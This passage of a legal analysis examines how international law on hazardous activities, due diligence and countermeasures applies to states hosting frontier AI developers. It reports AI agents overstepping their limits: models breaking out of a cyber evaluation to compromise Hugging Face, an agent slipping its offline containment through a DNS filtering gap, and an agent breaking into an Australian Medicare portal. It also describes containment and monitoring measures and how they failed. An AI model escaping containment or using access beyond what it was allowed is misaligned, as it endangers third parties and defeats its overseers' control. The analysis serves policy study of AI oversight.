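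But the person who misuses a model has to create a danger, whereas the saboteur releases one that already exists. Misusing a model looks more like stealing a gun from the armoury and shooting someone. The ILC's texts therefore probably don't cover such misuse, even though it may be one of the more likely ways for AI to kill many people. If the person made the pathogen in a laboratory, that work could itself be a hazardous activity, and the state where the laboratory stood would then have duties.

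The rules on hazardous activities do not cover jobs lost to AI. Wages lost because customers abroad prefer a cheaper machine are not harm to persons, property or the environment, and no physical consequence of the activity caused the loss. Unemployment can ruin people's health, but it does so through loss of income, so that harm also fails the requirement of a physical consequence. An affected state could argue that the ILC excluded harm from "State policies" and that a private company selling software is not carrying out a state policy, but its claim would still fail for these reasons.

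A state that feared a rival's AI programme because it might tip the balance of power would be objecting to the programme's future use, as it would with an arsenal. General international law gives that objection little support. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States, the ICJ held that no rule limits a state's level of armaments unless the state has accepted one. The articles could still apply to the same programme because of the risk that the system escapes. A neighbour could then ask for an assessment of that risk, but could not use the articles to ask its rival to forgo the military advantage.

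### Training, internal use and release

According to the commentary, the rules cover planned activities as well as those under way, so they can apply before a model exists. During training, the main doubt is whether anyone can identify a risk yet, since developers may not know what a model can do until they test it. The ILC considers that danger depends mostly on the particular application and manner of operation, which makes it hard to treat every large training run as hazardous. The case would be stronger for a run that aimed at abilities already known to be dangerous.

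If a company in one state trains its model in a data centre in another, the state with the data centre cannot disclaim the work as foreign, because the ILC treated territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. The company's home state may also have jurisdiction. If both do, each must comply with the duties, jointly where appropriate.

Internal use fits the texts best. A developer that lets an unreleased model write code or run experiments on its own network has something like a dangerous substance on its premises. There is one site and one operator, and the main danger to other countries is that the system gets out. A government's duties under these texts are clearest at this stage, which it would overlook if it thought only released products needed regulation.

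After release, the danger comes increasingly from users. A company that runs a model on its own computers still carries on the activity and can change the model or switch it off, so the state's duties continue. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anybody can run a copy. The state of origin might argue that the activity on its territory ended with publication. Each country where people run copies could then become a state of origin for what happens on its own territory. The first state would have lost its best opportunity to prevent harm, which is a reason to assess the risk before publication.

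### Corfu Channel and the duty not to permit harmful acts

Customary law includes rules outside the ILC's texts, and an affected state would turn next to the *Corfu Channel* case. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ based Albania's responsibility partly on every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". The court did not require physical consequences or limit the duty to environmental harm.

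*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, derives two conditions from the case. The state must have known of the potential harm, and reasonable action by the state must have had a real chance of preventing or reducing that harm. The presence of the danger on its territory does not alone prove that the state knew.

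*'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) is the fullest application of this duty to AI. It describes international law as a patchwork of duties to protect others, each of which requires diligence in its own way. It identifies two that apply generally: the *Corfu Channel* duty and the no-harm rule, under which states must prevent and redress significant harm that crosses their borders.

In their account, the *Corfu Channel* duty extends to what a state should have known. They reason that AI systems are well known to fail in situations they were not trained for, so a state may be taken to know of harm from such use. Their example is a government that lets companies on its territory use facial recognition on ethnic groups abroad that the software was not trained to recognise. This argument is persuasive for a documented type of failure, but less so for an advanced system that behaves in a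 wholly new way, because general awareness that AI can go wrong may not amount to knowledge of that particular danger.

The duty also requires an act contrary to another state's rights. Coco and Dias accept that a private person can commit such an act. An escaped model is not a person, and its developer may have meant no harm, but the mines in the Corfu Channel are a helpful precedent. They also did damage without anyone choosing the moment, and the court never established who laid them. A state has a right to territorial integrity, and wrecking its power grid from abroad would plausibly violate that right.

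The *Corfu Channel* duty is especially useful for the epidemic, which the ILC's texts probably do not cover. If a government learned that a group on its territory was using a model to make a pathogen for release abroad, it would have to act, regardless of how the software worked. A breach would be much harder to show if the government knew only that the model might help someone somewhere do this. The duty does not cover job losses or shifts in military power, because no state has a general right to be protected from foreign competition or to remain as strong as its neighbours.

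The timing of a breach limits the duty's value in every case. Coco and Dias think a state breaches the duty only when the harmful act takes place, though they cite a writer who disagrees. They think the state of origin breaches the no-harm rule even later, when it fails to compensate for harm that has occurred. They rely on Walton and Crootof for this second view, which is open to the same objection, that the ICJ has treated carelessness itself as the wrong.

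### Whether the no-harm rule covers harm that is not physical

Coco and Dias argue that the no-harm rule is wider than the ILC's articles and covers at least some non-physical harm. They would apply it to the use of AI to steal private data and to disinformation campaigns against another country's population. They point out that the rule grew out of disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, well before governments worried about the natural environment. Ridings (2024), in *La diligence due en droit international*, similarly traces due diligence to nineteenth-century disputes about neutrality and the protection of foreigners.

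The history shows that these duties aren't limited to pollution. The evidence that they cover non-physical harm is weaker. Coco and Dias cite revenue lost through the drawing of boundaries, anxiety about potential nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating people. They rely on a single judge's separate opinion for the first. The other two depend on a physical hazard, so they don't show that the duties apply to an activity without one.

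Some treaties cover particular kinds of non-physical harm. Coco and Dias mention the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, under which states must prevent electrical installations from disrupting telecommunications in other member states. An affected state might invoke it if an escaped AI system brought down its telephone network. They also cite a 1936 convention against broadcasts that incite war. Such treaties may reflect a general rule, or they may show that states thought they needed a special agreement for each kind of non-physical harm.

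The ICJ's climate opinion has strengthened the no-harm rule in one respect. As Northeastern University's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) recounts, the court rejected the argument that climate change was too diffuse for the duty of prevention to apply. In May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution that closely followed the court's language. A host state therefore can't easily escape the duty by arguing that AI risk is global and has many contributors. But greenhouse gases cause physical damage, so the opinion does not settle whether the rule covers non-physical harms such as stolen data or false news.

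### What governments have accepted for cyberspace

State practice on cyber operations is the nearest guide to what governments would accept for AI, and it is divided. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out with information technology.

A later expert group explained in 2021 that a state has the knowledge the norm requires if it is aware of the wrongful act or has received notice of it in good faith. The state should then take reasonable and feasible steps to investigate and stop the act, but it need not monitor everything on its networks. A government worried about a foreign AI system therefore has reason to send a detailed warning early, because the host state cannot then easily deny knowledge.

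Still, the norm fits an AI accident poorly because it concerns internationally wrongful acts, and a private company that loses control of its model has not necessarily committed one. The *Corfu Channel* duty is wider, which is one reason it matters whether that duty applies online as binding law.

Finland, France and the Netherlands have described due diligence in this field as both a principle and an obligation, according to Coco and Dias. The European Union later announced a declaration on international law in cyberspace that covers due diligence. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* reports that all EU member states and several other states supported it. But the final report of the UN OEWG, a working group open to all states that met from 2021 to 2025, again described the agreed norms as voluntary and non-binding. This shows that the states that believe in a legal duty could not get every state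 to affirm it. It does not disprove the duty, because states can hold that a norm is voluntary and that a similar legal duty exists alongside it. In June 2026, UNIDIR still found governments disagreeing about the duty's legal status, the knowledge it requires and how serious the harm must be.

### The dispute over a general duty of due diligence

Some international lawyers deny that any general duty of due diligence exists. They regard diligence as a standard that belongs to particular rules. A state must be diligent in protecting an embassy, for example, because a specific rule requires it to protect embassies. On this view, no one can accuse a government of lacking diligence over AI without first naming the rule that required it. Those who doubt that a general duty applies in cyberspace add that too few states have acted as though bound by one there for a customary rule to have formed.

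This objection is sound against anyone who treats due diligence as a free-standing duty to be careful about everything. It is weaker against Coco and Dias, who avoid the argument over labels and rely on particular rules, including the one in *Corfu Channel*. The disagreement is over how far that rule extends. The ICJ called it a general and well-recognised principle, and nobody has identified an exception for software. Those who doubt that it applies online have to explain why a government that knowingly ignores a danger to its neighbours should be treated more leniently when the danger is a program.

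Some governments would go beyond *Corfu Channel*. The General Assembly's question to the ICJ about climate change, reproduced in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General*, listed "the duty of due diligence" separately from the principle of preventing environmental harm. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, recalled that several states argued in those proceedings for a duty that would extend beyond the environment and not require harm to be significant. Most participating states linked due diligence to primary obligations in some way, which is compatible with either side's view.

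Oyarzábal suggested treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation, prevention as its elaboration for the environment, and due diligence as the standard for judging compliance. If the ILC adopted that scheme, a state could argue that the no-harm rule covers AI even where the environmental rules do not. He also warned against using environmental law as a template for all other fields. The International Law Association, a private body, tried to study due diligence across all fields but gave up because it lacked a workable method. The ILC has not yet answered Ridings's question about a general duty.

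As of late 2026, if a government knows that AI activity on its territory poses a specific danger to another state's people or infrastructure, and could do something about it, it probably has a binding duty to act under *Corfu Channel*. A duty to look for such dangers, assess them and consult about them has firm support only where the harm would be physical.

### When neither the ILC's texts nor the wider duty applies

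An affected state may have no general rule to rely on for job losses, military superiority or much of the misuse of released models. The host government would then have no duty to assess the activity, warn anyone or hold talks, and the Loss Allocation Principles would not even recommend compensation. The affected state would need a rule on the particular subject.

For the epidemic, the relevant rule is Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires each party to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. A government must therefore act against a person making such a weapon, but it is doubtful whether it must also restrict a general-purpose model that the person used.

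The prohibition on the use of force applies to military AI once a state attacks. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that a state that deploys AI in cyber operations should answer for the consequences it could reasonably have foreseen, even unintended ones. The example is Stuxnet, malicious software that was aimed at particular industrial control systems but spread well beyond them. Humanitarian law would also apply in war, and Coco and Dias stress that part of it binds states in peacetime, when they develop or sell AI systems that may be used in an armed conflict. None of these rules prohibits a state from becoming stronger than its rivals.

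Human rights law has the widest potential reach. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* bases a duty to regulate AI on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against serious or irreversible harm. This argument does not require physical consequences in the ILC's sense, and the UN Human Rights Committee accepts that a state can violate the right to life by exposing people to a threat even if nobody dies. But the argument depends on precaution being a general principle of law, and the principle's legal content remains in dispute. Human rights treaties also chiefly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, so a claim on behalf of people abroad would face an initial objection on jurisdiction.

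States could remove most of these doubts by agreement. The ILC noted that governments are free to specify in a regional or bilateral treaty which activities the duties of prevention cover. If two governments listed the training and internal use of advanced AI systems in such a treaty, the duties would apply to those activities between them regardless of what "physical consequences" means.

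## Whether states that host AI developers take the care required

The duty of prevention probably covers advanced AI that could escape its developer's control and damage equipment abroad. If so, the ILC's articles suggest checking the host state's law for five things: permission before the work starts, a risk assessment that officials evaluate, continued monitoring, a power to halt the work, and notice to other states at risk. The United States, China and the European Union each have some of these for AI products, but none has all five for models still in training or testing, the stages at which the best-documented escapes of 2026 happened.

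### The law in December 2026

The main federal instrument in the United States is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers can choose whether to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, although Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

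The government finalised the voluntary framework in August without publishing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, treats it as a de facto licensing system. Conner leaves open whether it prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, the framework would make it harder for other states to find out about the danger it is meant to manage.

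In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

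The binding American rules come from the states. International law treats California's conduct as conduct of the United States, so the federal government can cite California's law in its defence. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The Act defines catastrophic risk by the number of people hurt or the money lost, regardless of location, so it can cover harm abroad. But the penalty is a fine of at most $1 million per violation, and California can't use the Act to order a company to stop training a model.

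New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Pillsbury described growing tension between such state laws and federal policy. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on a bipartisan House proposal that would override state AI laws for three years. If Congress did this without replacing California's rules, the United States would lose most of the binding law it could cite to show that it takes the care required.

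The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, conduct its own evaluations of models, and order providers to restrict or withdraw them.

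The Act has two gaps that matter to a state outside the EU. It generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although a voluntary code of practice asks developers to begin assessing risk earlier. It also requires providers to assess systemic risks "at Union level", so a provider need not assess the risks to a country such as Brazil. France, which hosts the developer Mistral, has left the supervision of these models to the Commission. That does not relieve France of its duty as the state of origin if the Commission lacks the necessary powers.

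China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with regulators before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials may inspect such services and order their suspension. The assessments deal largely with the content a model might produce, and the measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but only in general terms. Chinese officials could probably stop any laboratory they wanted to, but it is less clear that any rule requires them to inspect what laboratories are doing.

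| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before training | None | None | None |
| Permission before release | None required; voluntary federal access | Assessment and filing for many public services | None; notice to the Commission |
| Risk assessment | California requires large developers to publish a framework and send summaries | Required for many public services, mainly on content | Required for models with systemic risk |
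| Monitoring | Incident reports to California | Inspection of public services | Incident reports; the Commission may test models |
| Power to halt | No power specific to AI | Officials may suspend services | The Commission may restrict or withdraw marketed models |
| Duty in AI law to warn foreign states | None | None | None towards states outside the EU |

A government need not copy the ILC's list, because due diligence leaves it some choice of means. The United States may also have powers beyond its AI laws. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department required export licences for two of Anthropic's models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. If that report is right, the government can already stop some transfers of a dangerous model abroad, though an export licence would do little about a model that escapes by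 itself.

### What governments know about the danger

The care required depends on what a properly informed government would know, and in 2026 the companies and public bodies published a great deal. On 1 September, the American developer OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities. OpenAI uses that term for a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

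The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then tested the claim. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that both models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted weakness. The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute still thought the result supported OpenAI's rating.

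A test of this kind measures whether a model can attack when told to, not whether it would attack unprompted. Governments' evidence on the second question comes from incidents. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a cyber evaluation and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack together with Astra's abilities as evidence of growing risk. OpenAI disclosed six further incidents in September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported them, along with a new internal process for raising safety issues.

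Earlier in the year, a government could have answered more cautiously. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred other experts published in February 2026, found that existing systems still lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control, that the relevant abilities were improving, and that experts disagreed about how likely such a disaster was. The summer's incidents did not settle that disagreement, because none came close to a catastrophe, but they made it unreasonable to treat an AI system's escape onto other people's computers as speculation.

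The American government can least plausibly claim ignorance, because its own order gives the NSA a classified process for measuring these abilities. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* of 2025 already listed loss of control among the risks, so Chinese officials would also have trouble claiming ignorance. The OpenAI and British documents are all public, and any ministry with a competent AI adviser could have read them.

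### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September, OpenAI was training an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, on a search exercise. The agent was supposed to work offline, with its web traffic directed to a stored copy of the internet. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and sent questions through that gap to a public chatbot.

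日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of the company's account, reports that monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. The run stopped only after two and a half hours. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* also reports a kill switch failure.

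OpenAI stopped the run, then also halted other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. By its account, the whole pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. The company acknowledged in its incident report that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. This was OpenAI's second pause in under three months. Kahn pointed out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that the escape came after the improvements the company had announced in August.

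A few messages to a chatbot are not significant harm, so the incident gave no other state a claim to compensation. It is better understood as a near miss, which can show whether the host state had precautions in place. On the ILC's standard, the United States should have required someone independent of the company to examine the containment before the run. It should also have had a rule requiring escapes to be reported to officials within hours, and the legal power to keep the run stopped until the gap in containment was fixed. If the escape had endangered systems abroad, the United States should have warned the governments concerned.

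The public record shows that OpenAI itself found the escape, chose to pause, published a report five days later and decided when to resume. No federal law required it to do any of this. California's reporting duty may not have applied either, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death or injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only where this demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a lawyer could argue that a query through a badly filtered service does not demonstrate such a risk. As of early December, there was no public sign that a federal agency had ordered the pause, inspected the repairs or notified another government. Officials may have done some of this privately, and the company may have briefed them.

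An official inspection might not have made any difference, since OpenAI's own specialists missed the gap only weeks after a serious attack had given them good reason to look for one. Due diligence does not require a government to find every fault. But the federal government had public notice by August that containment at OpenAI had failed, and it adopted no binding rule on containment before it failed again.

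In an earlier incident that did cross a border, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament by the Australian government to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an inbox meant for security tips from the public.

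Australia therefore learned of the breach almost twelve weeks after it happened, from OpenAI rather than the US government. The Australian government was also slow in its own handling, as staff first saw the email about a day and a half after it arrived, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident.

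OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, so this harm was probably not significant either. The delay matters more, because if the agent had damaged the portal or left a way back in, Australia would have needed to know in June, and American law had no procedure for telling it. OpenAI's current policy is to disclose failures of its safeguards where this is possible and appropriate. 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal advisory group decides when staff disagree about publication. This is reasonable for a company, but it lets the business that caused the danger decide whether to warn a foreign government.

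### Whether company safeguards count

Since November, OpenAI has described a much stricter system in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which separates research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break the containment. A central control can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and it should still work if the researchers' own programs contain no stop function.

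These measures reduce the danger to other countries no matter who adopted them. A host government could rely on them as part of its defence, because the aim is to prevent harm and regulation that duplicated good private practice would add little. But the government would need to know that the practice was good and that the company could not quietly abandon it. The best evidence on whether the practice is good comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

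In an October 2026 review, METR examined a claim by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

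METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government that read only the published report would have overrated the safeguards. The review is therefore evidence that a state takes too little care if it accepts what its companies publish without checking it. The review also gives reason to doubt that the present level of safety will last, since risk is low partly because models' capabilities are limited, and that reason disappears as models improve.

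Outside review can work when companies allow it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk from models automating research, and expected the company to revise the public text in line with an updated review. But METR can't require access or order changes, and it answers to no government. The auditors that the six companies have promised to hire may have the same weakness, unless the January standards give them some independence from the companies that pay them.

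Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed turning much of this into law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves.

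Sacks may be right about the motive, and rules written by the largest developers would deserve suspicion. But under the law of prevention, the proposals matter mainly as evidence of what is feasible, because a state need only take measures that are reasonably available. It is hard for the United States to argue that compulsory testing would be impractical when the head of a leading developer asks for it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though the company treats full safety cases as an aspiration. Both companies' requests for such rules are also decent evidence that American law does not yet contain them.

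### The case for the host states

A host state's best defence is that nobody has agreed what a careful government should require. Nuclear inspectors can consult decades of international safety standards, but AI has no comparable standards, and OpenAI was still promising to advocate compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop. A court would hesitate to condemn a government for failing to adopt a standard that does not exist. This defence is persuasive when the dispute is about, for example, how much testing is enough or what level of risk is tolerable. It is much less persuasive when a government requires no assessment at all, because a state can ask a company to examine the danger before anyone has agreed on the ideal method.

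The novelty of the technology gives states an excuse for a while. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier, whereas they now do most of the programming at the leading developers. Legislatures rarely work that fast, and a hurried law might have regulated the wrong thing. But the duty includes keeping up with technology, so the excuse weakens with every published incident, and a government that was reasonably surprised by one in July could no longer reasonably be surprised by a similar one in September.

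All three jurisdictions can also point to existing regulation. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice, so these rules affect what developers do. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes, though, that OpenAI's internal practices sometimes go beyond legal requirements. In practice, the United States gains some protection from European rules that bind American companies when they sell in Europe. It would be odd for the United States to claim that protection as its own diligence, particularly for models not yet on the European market.

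Governments can legitimately withhold some of what they know for reasons of secrecy. Publishing the NSA's tests could show attackers which methods work, and publishing a developer's containment design could help someone defeat it. The secrecy exception would cover both, but the government would still owe other states a general description of a risk it had found. The US government could have warned Australia that an American AI agent had entered a government server without revealing anything about how the model worked.

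A state may weigh the benefits of AI development when it decides which precautions are proportionate. The same abilities that let a model break into a network can help the network's owners find and repair the flaws first, and the American order tries to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to such tools. These benefits could justify accepting a small risk or choosing quick tests over slow ones, but they don't justify leaving the risk unexamined, since a state can't weigh a benefit against a danger without some estimate of the danger.

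### What is probably required now

If the duty of prevention applies, the decisions on impact assessment and due diligence support four requirements for states that host developers whose models are known to have dangerous abilities. The state should require an assessment that includes harm abroad, and have a competent public body evaluate it, both before a model is used internally and before it is released. It should require companies to report promptly when a model escapes. It should give officials the legal power to make a company correct a serious fault or stop the work until the fault is corrected. And it should warn another country when it learns of a specific danger to that country.

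The United States probably falls short of the first three for training and internal use, despite California's law. Whether it has failed on the fourth depends on what officials knew and when, which the public record doesn't establish. It is the most exposed because it hosts the companies in the documented incidents and has the best information about them. The EU does better on assessment and on the power to intervene, but mostly for models on its own market. China has strong powers over services offered to the public, but its published rules contain little about a model that escapes from a laboratory. A court would also want evidence of enforcement, which might make any of these assessments better or worse.

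Other measures are still only proposals, including a licence for every large training run, resident evaluators, full safety cases, Amodei's waiting period and a general pause. Rejecting all of these would not in itself breach the duty, provided the government had another effective way to control the risk. Some could later become part of the required standard, because what counts as proper care changes with practice and knowledge. The control standards that the six American companies have promised for January may be an early example. If they prove workable, a government that lets another developer ignore them will find it harder to argue that nobody knew what care required.

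## What each view allows an affected state to do

A government that thinks another state has been careless with a dangerous AI project may want to go beyond protest and take countermeasures. These are lawful only if they meet every condition in the Responsibility Articles, the first of which is that the other state has already breached an international obligation.

### The conditions for countermeasures

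The Convention on Biological Diversity reprints the relevant provisions, Articles 22 and 49 to 54. Article 22 excuses an otherwise wrongful act "if and to the extent" that it is a countermeasure. Under Article 49, an injured state may take countermeasures only against a state that has committed a wrongful act, and only to make that state end the breach and repair the harm.

A state that takes countermeasures has to be right about the breach. According to the International Law Commission (2001), such a state "acts at its peril", so an honest mistake is no defence. Suppose a government took countermeasures against another state, relying on a leaked document to show that nobody had ever inspected an AI laboratory there. If that state's officials had inspected the laboratory in secret, the government would have committed a wrongful act by taking the countermeasures.

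The ICJ applied these rules in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned its share of the work, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted the river onto its own territory. Slovakia, which took over the project, argued among other things that the diversion was a countermeasure. The court agreed that Hungary had breached the treaty, but held that the diversion was still unlawful because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river and was therefore disproportionate.

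Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. It does not have to take the same form as the breach. In the air services arbitration, France refused to let an American airline change aircraft in London on flights from the west coast. The United States responded by suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted this as proportionate, partly because the principle in dispute was important.

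Proportionality is hard to judge before an AI accident. The injury may be no more than the loss of a right to information and talks, which would justify only mild pressure. A graver breach might justify more, for example if a government had knowingly let a company run a serious risk of killing many people abroad.

A countermeasure must also be temporary. The injured state suspends its own obligation and must resume performing it once the other state complies. As far as possible, it should choose measures that allow this. The International Law Commission accepted that some side effects can't be undone, but thought that irreparable damage to the other state could amount to punishment.

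Under Article 52, the injured state must first call on the other state to comply, then give notice of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. If it has to act at once to preserve its rights, it may skip the notice and the offer, but not the initial call to comply. It must suspend its countermeasures if the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless the other state obstructs the proceedings in bad faith.

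Article 50 bars countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force, or that violate fundamental human rights, the humanitarian rules against reprisals or any other peremptory norm (a rule from which states can't depart even by agreement). The injured state must also respect diplomats and embassies, and follow any dispute procedure that already applies between the two states. It could expel an ambassador over an AI dispute, because diplomatic law already allows that, but it could not search the embassy for evidence about the laboratory.

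Treaties can narrow the choice further. EU law has its own system of enforcement and excludes countermeasures between member states, so Germany could not suspend its EU obligations to France over a French AI laboratory. A countermeasure also does not excuse the breach of an obligation to a third state. Companies from third states may lose business as a side effect, but they have no complaint under these rules unless the measure breaches an obligation that the acting state owes their government.

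Only an injured state clearly has the right to take countermeasures. Under Article 42, a state is injured if the host owed the duty to it individually, or if the breach of a wider duty specially affects it. Other states may demand that the host stop breaching a duty owed to the international community as a whole, but Article 54 leaves open whether they may also take countermeasures.

### Responses in four situations

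The table assumes that the affected state is an injured state and has its facts right.

| Situation | Retorsion | Compensation if harm occurs | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules on hazardous activities do not cover the AI project | Available | From the company, if national law allows it | None, unless the host state broke another rule |
| The rules cover it and the host state controls it carefully | Available | The operator should pay; the host state owes only what it has agreed to pay | None, unless the host state refuses to pay a binding debt |
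| The rules cover it and the host state controls it carelessly | Available | From the operator, and from the host state for harm its neglect caused | Available to obtain proper care or reparation |
| A treaty binding both states bans it | Available | From the host state for harm its breach caused | Available to end the banned work, unless the treaty excludes them |

If dangerous AI development gives rise only to a duty to compensate, a careless host state is in the same legal position as a careful one. The affected state could take no countermeasures before an accident, and could take them afterwards only if the host state failed to pay compensation. If careless supervision is itself wrongful, the affected state can take them earlier. Critics of separating liability from responsibility would reach much the same result, although some would also treat the harm itself as a breach.

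A state can use retorsion in every situation, and it need not aim to end a breach. A government that wants a foreign AI programme shut down for good may say so, and may refuse visas to engineers from the company running it or end voluntary research cooperation until the programme is shut down. It could also stop selling the company advanced chips, if no trade agreement prohibits this.

The freedom to apply lawful pressure helps powerful states most. A country that makes essential chip-making equipment can lawfully put severe pressure on a foreign laboratory by withholding it, while a small country whose hospitals the laboratory endangers may have nothing to withhold. The International Law Commission saw a similar problem with countermeasures, which it thought more open to abuse because states are so unequal.

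### What a countermeasure may aim to achieve

If the host government's only wrong is that it supervised a company carelessly, the International Law Commission's account is that this neglect does not make the activity itself prohibited, so the breach ends when the government begins to take proper care. An affected state may use countermeasures to press the government to do so by requiring authorization, assessing the risk or notifying its neighbours. It may also seek a guarantee that the government will assess the company's next project, because Article 30 of the Responsibility Articles includes guarantees of non-repetition where circumstances require them. It cannot insist on closing the laboratory once the government has done what it had neglected to do.

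A temporary suspension may also be a legitimate aim. A government should assess a dangerous activity before allowing it to start, so it arguably remains in breach for as long as the activity continues without an assessment. The breach would end if the activity were paused until officials had assessed it. This continuing breach is a firmer basis for a suspension than Article 11 of the Prevention Articles, which may not reflect customary law. In *Pulp Mills*, however, the ICJ did not stop the project even though Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations.

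An affected state has a better case for countermeasures while a training run continues, or while the company is still using the resulting model. The International Law Commission thought it highly unlikely that a state could properly face countermeasures merely for refusing an apology or similar satisfaction after it had ended its breach and offered compensation. If a training run finishes without causing harm, an affected state may have little to demand beyond an apology or similar satisfaction for a government's failure to assess the run.

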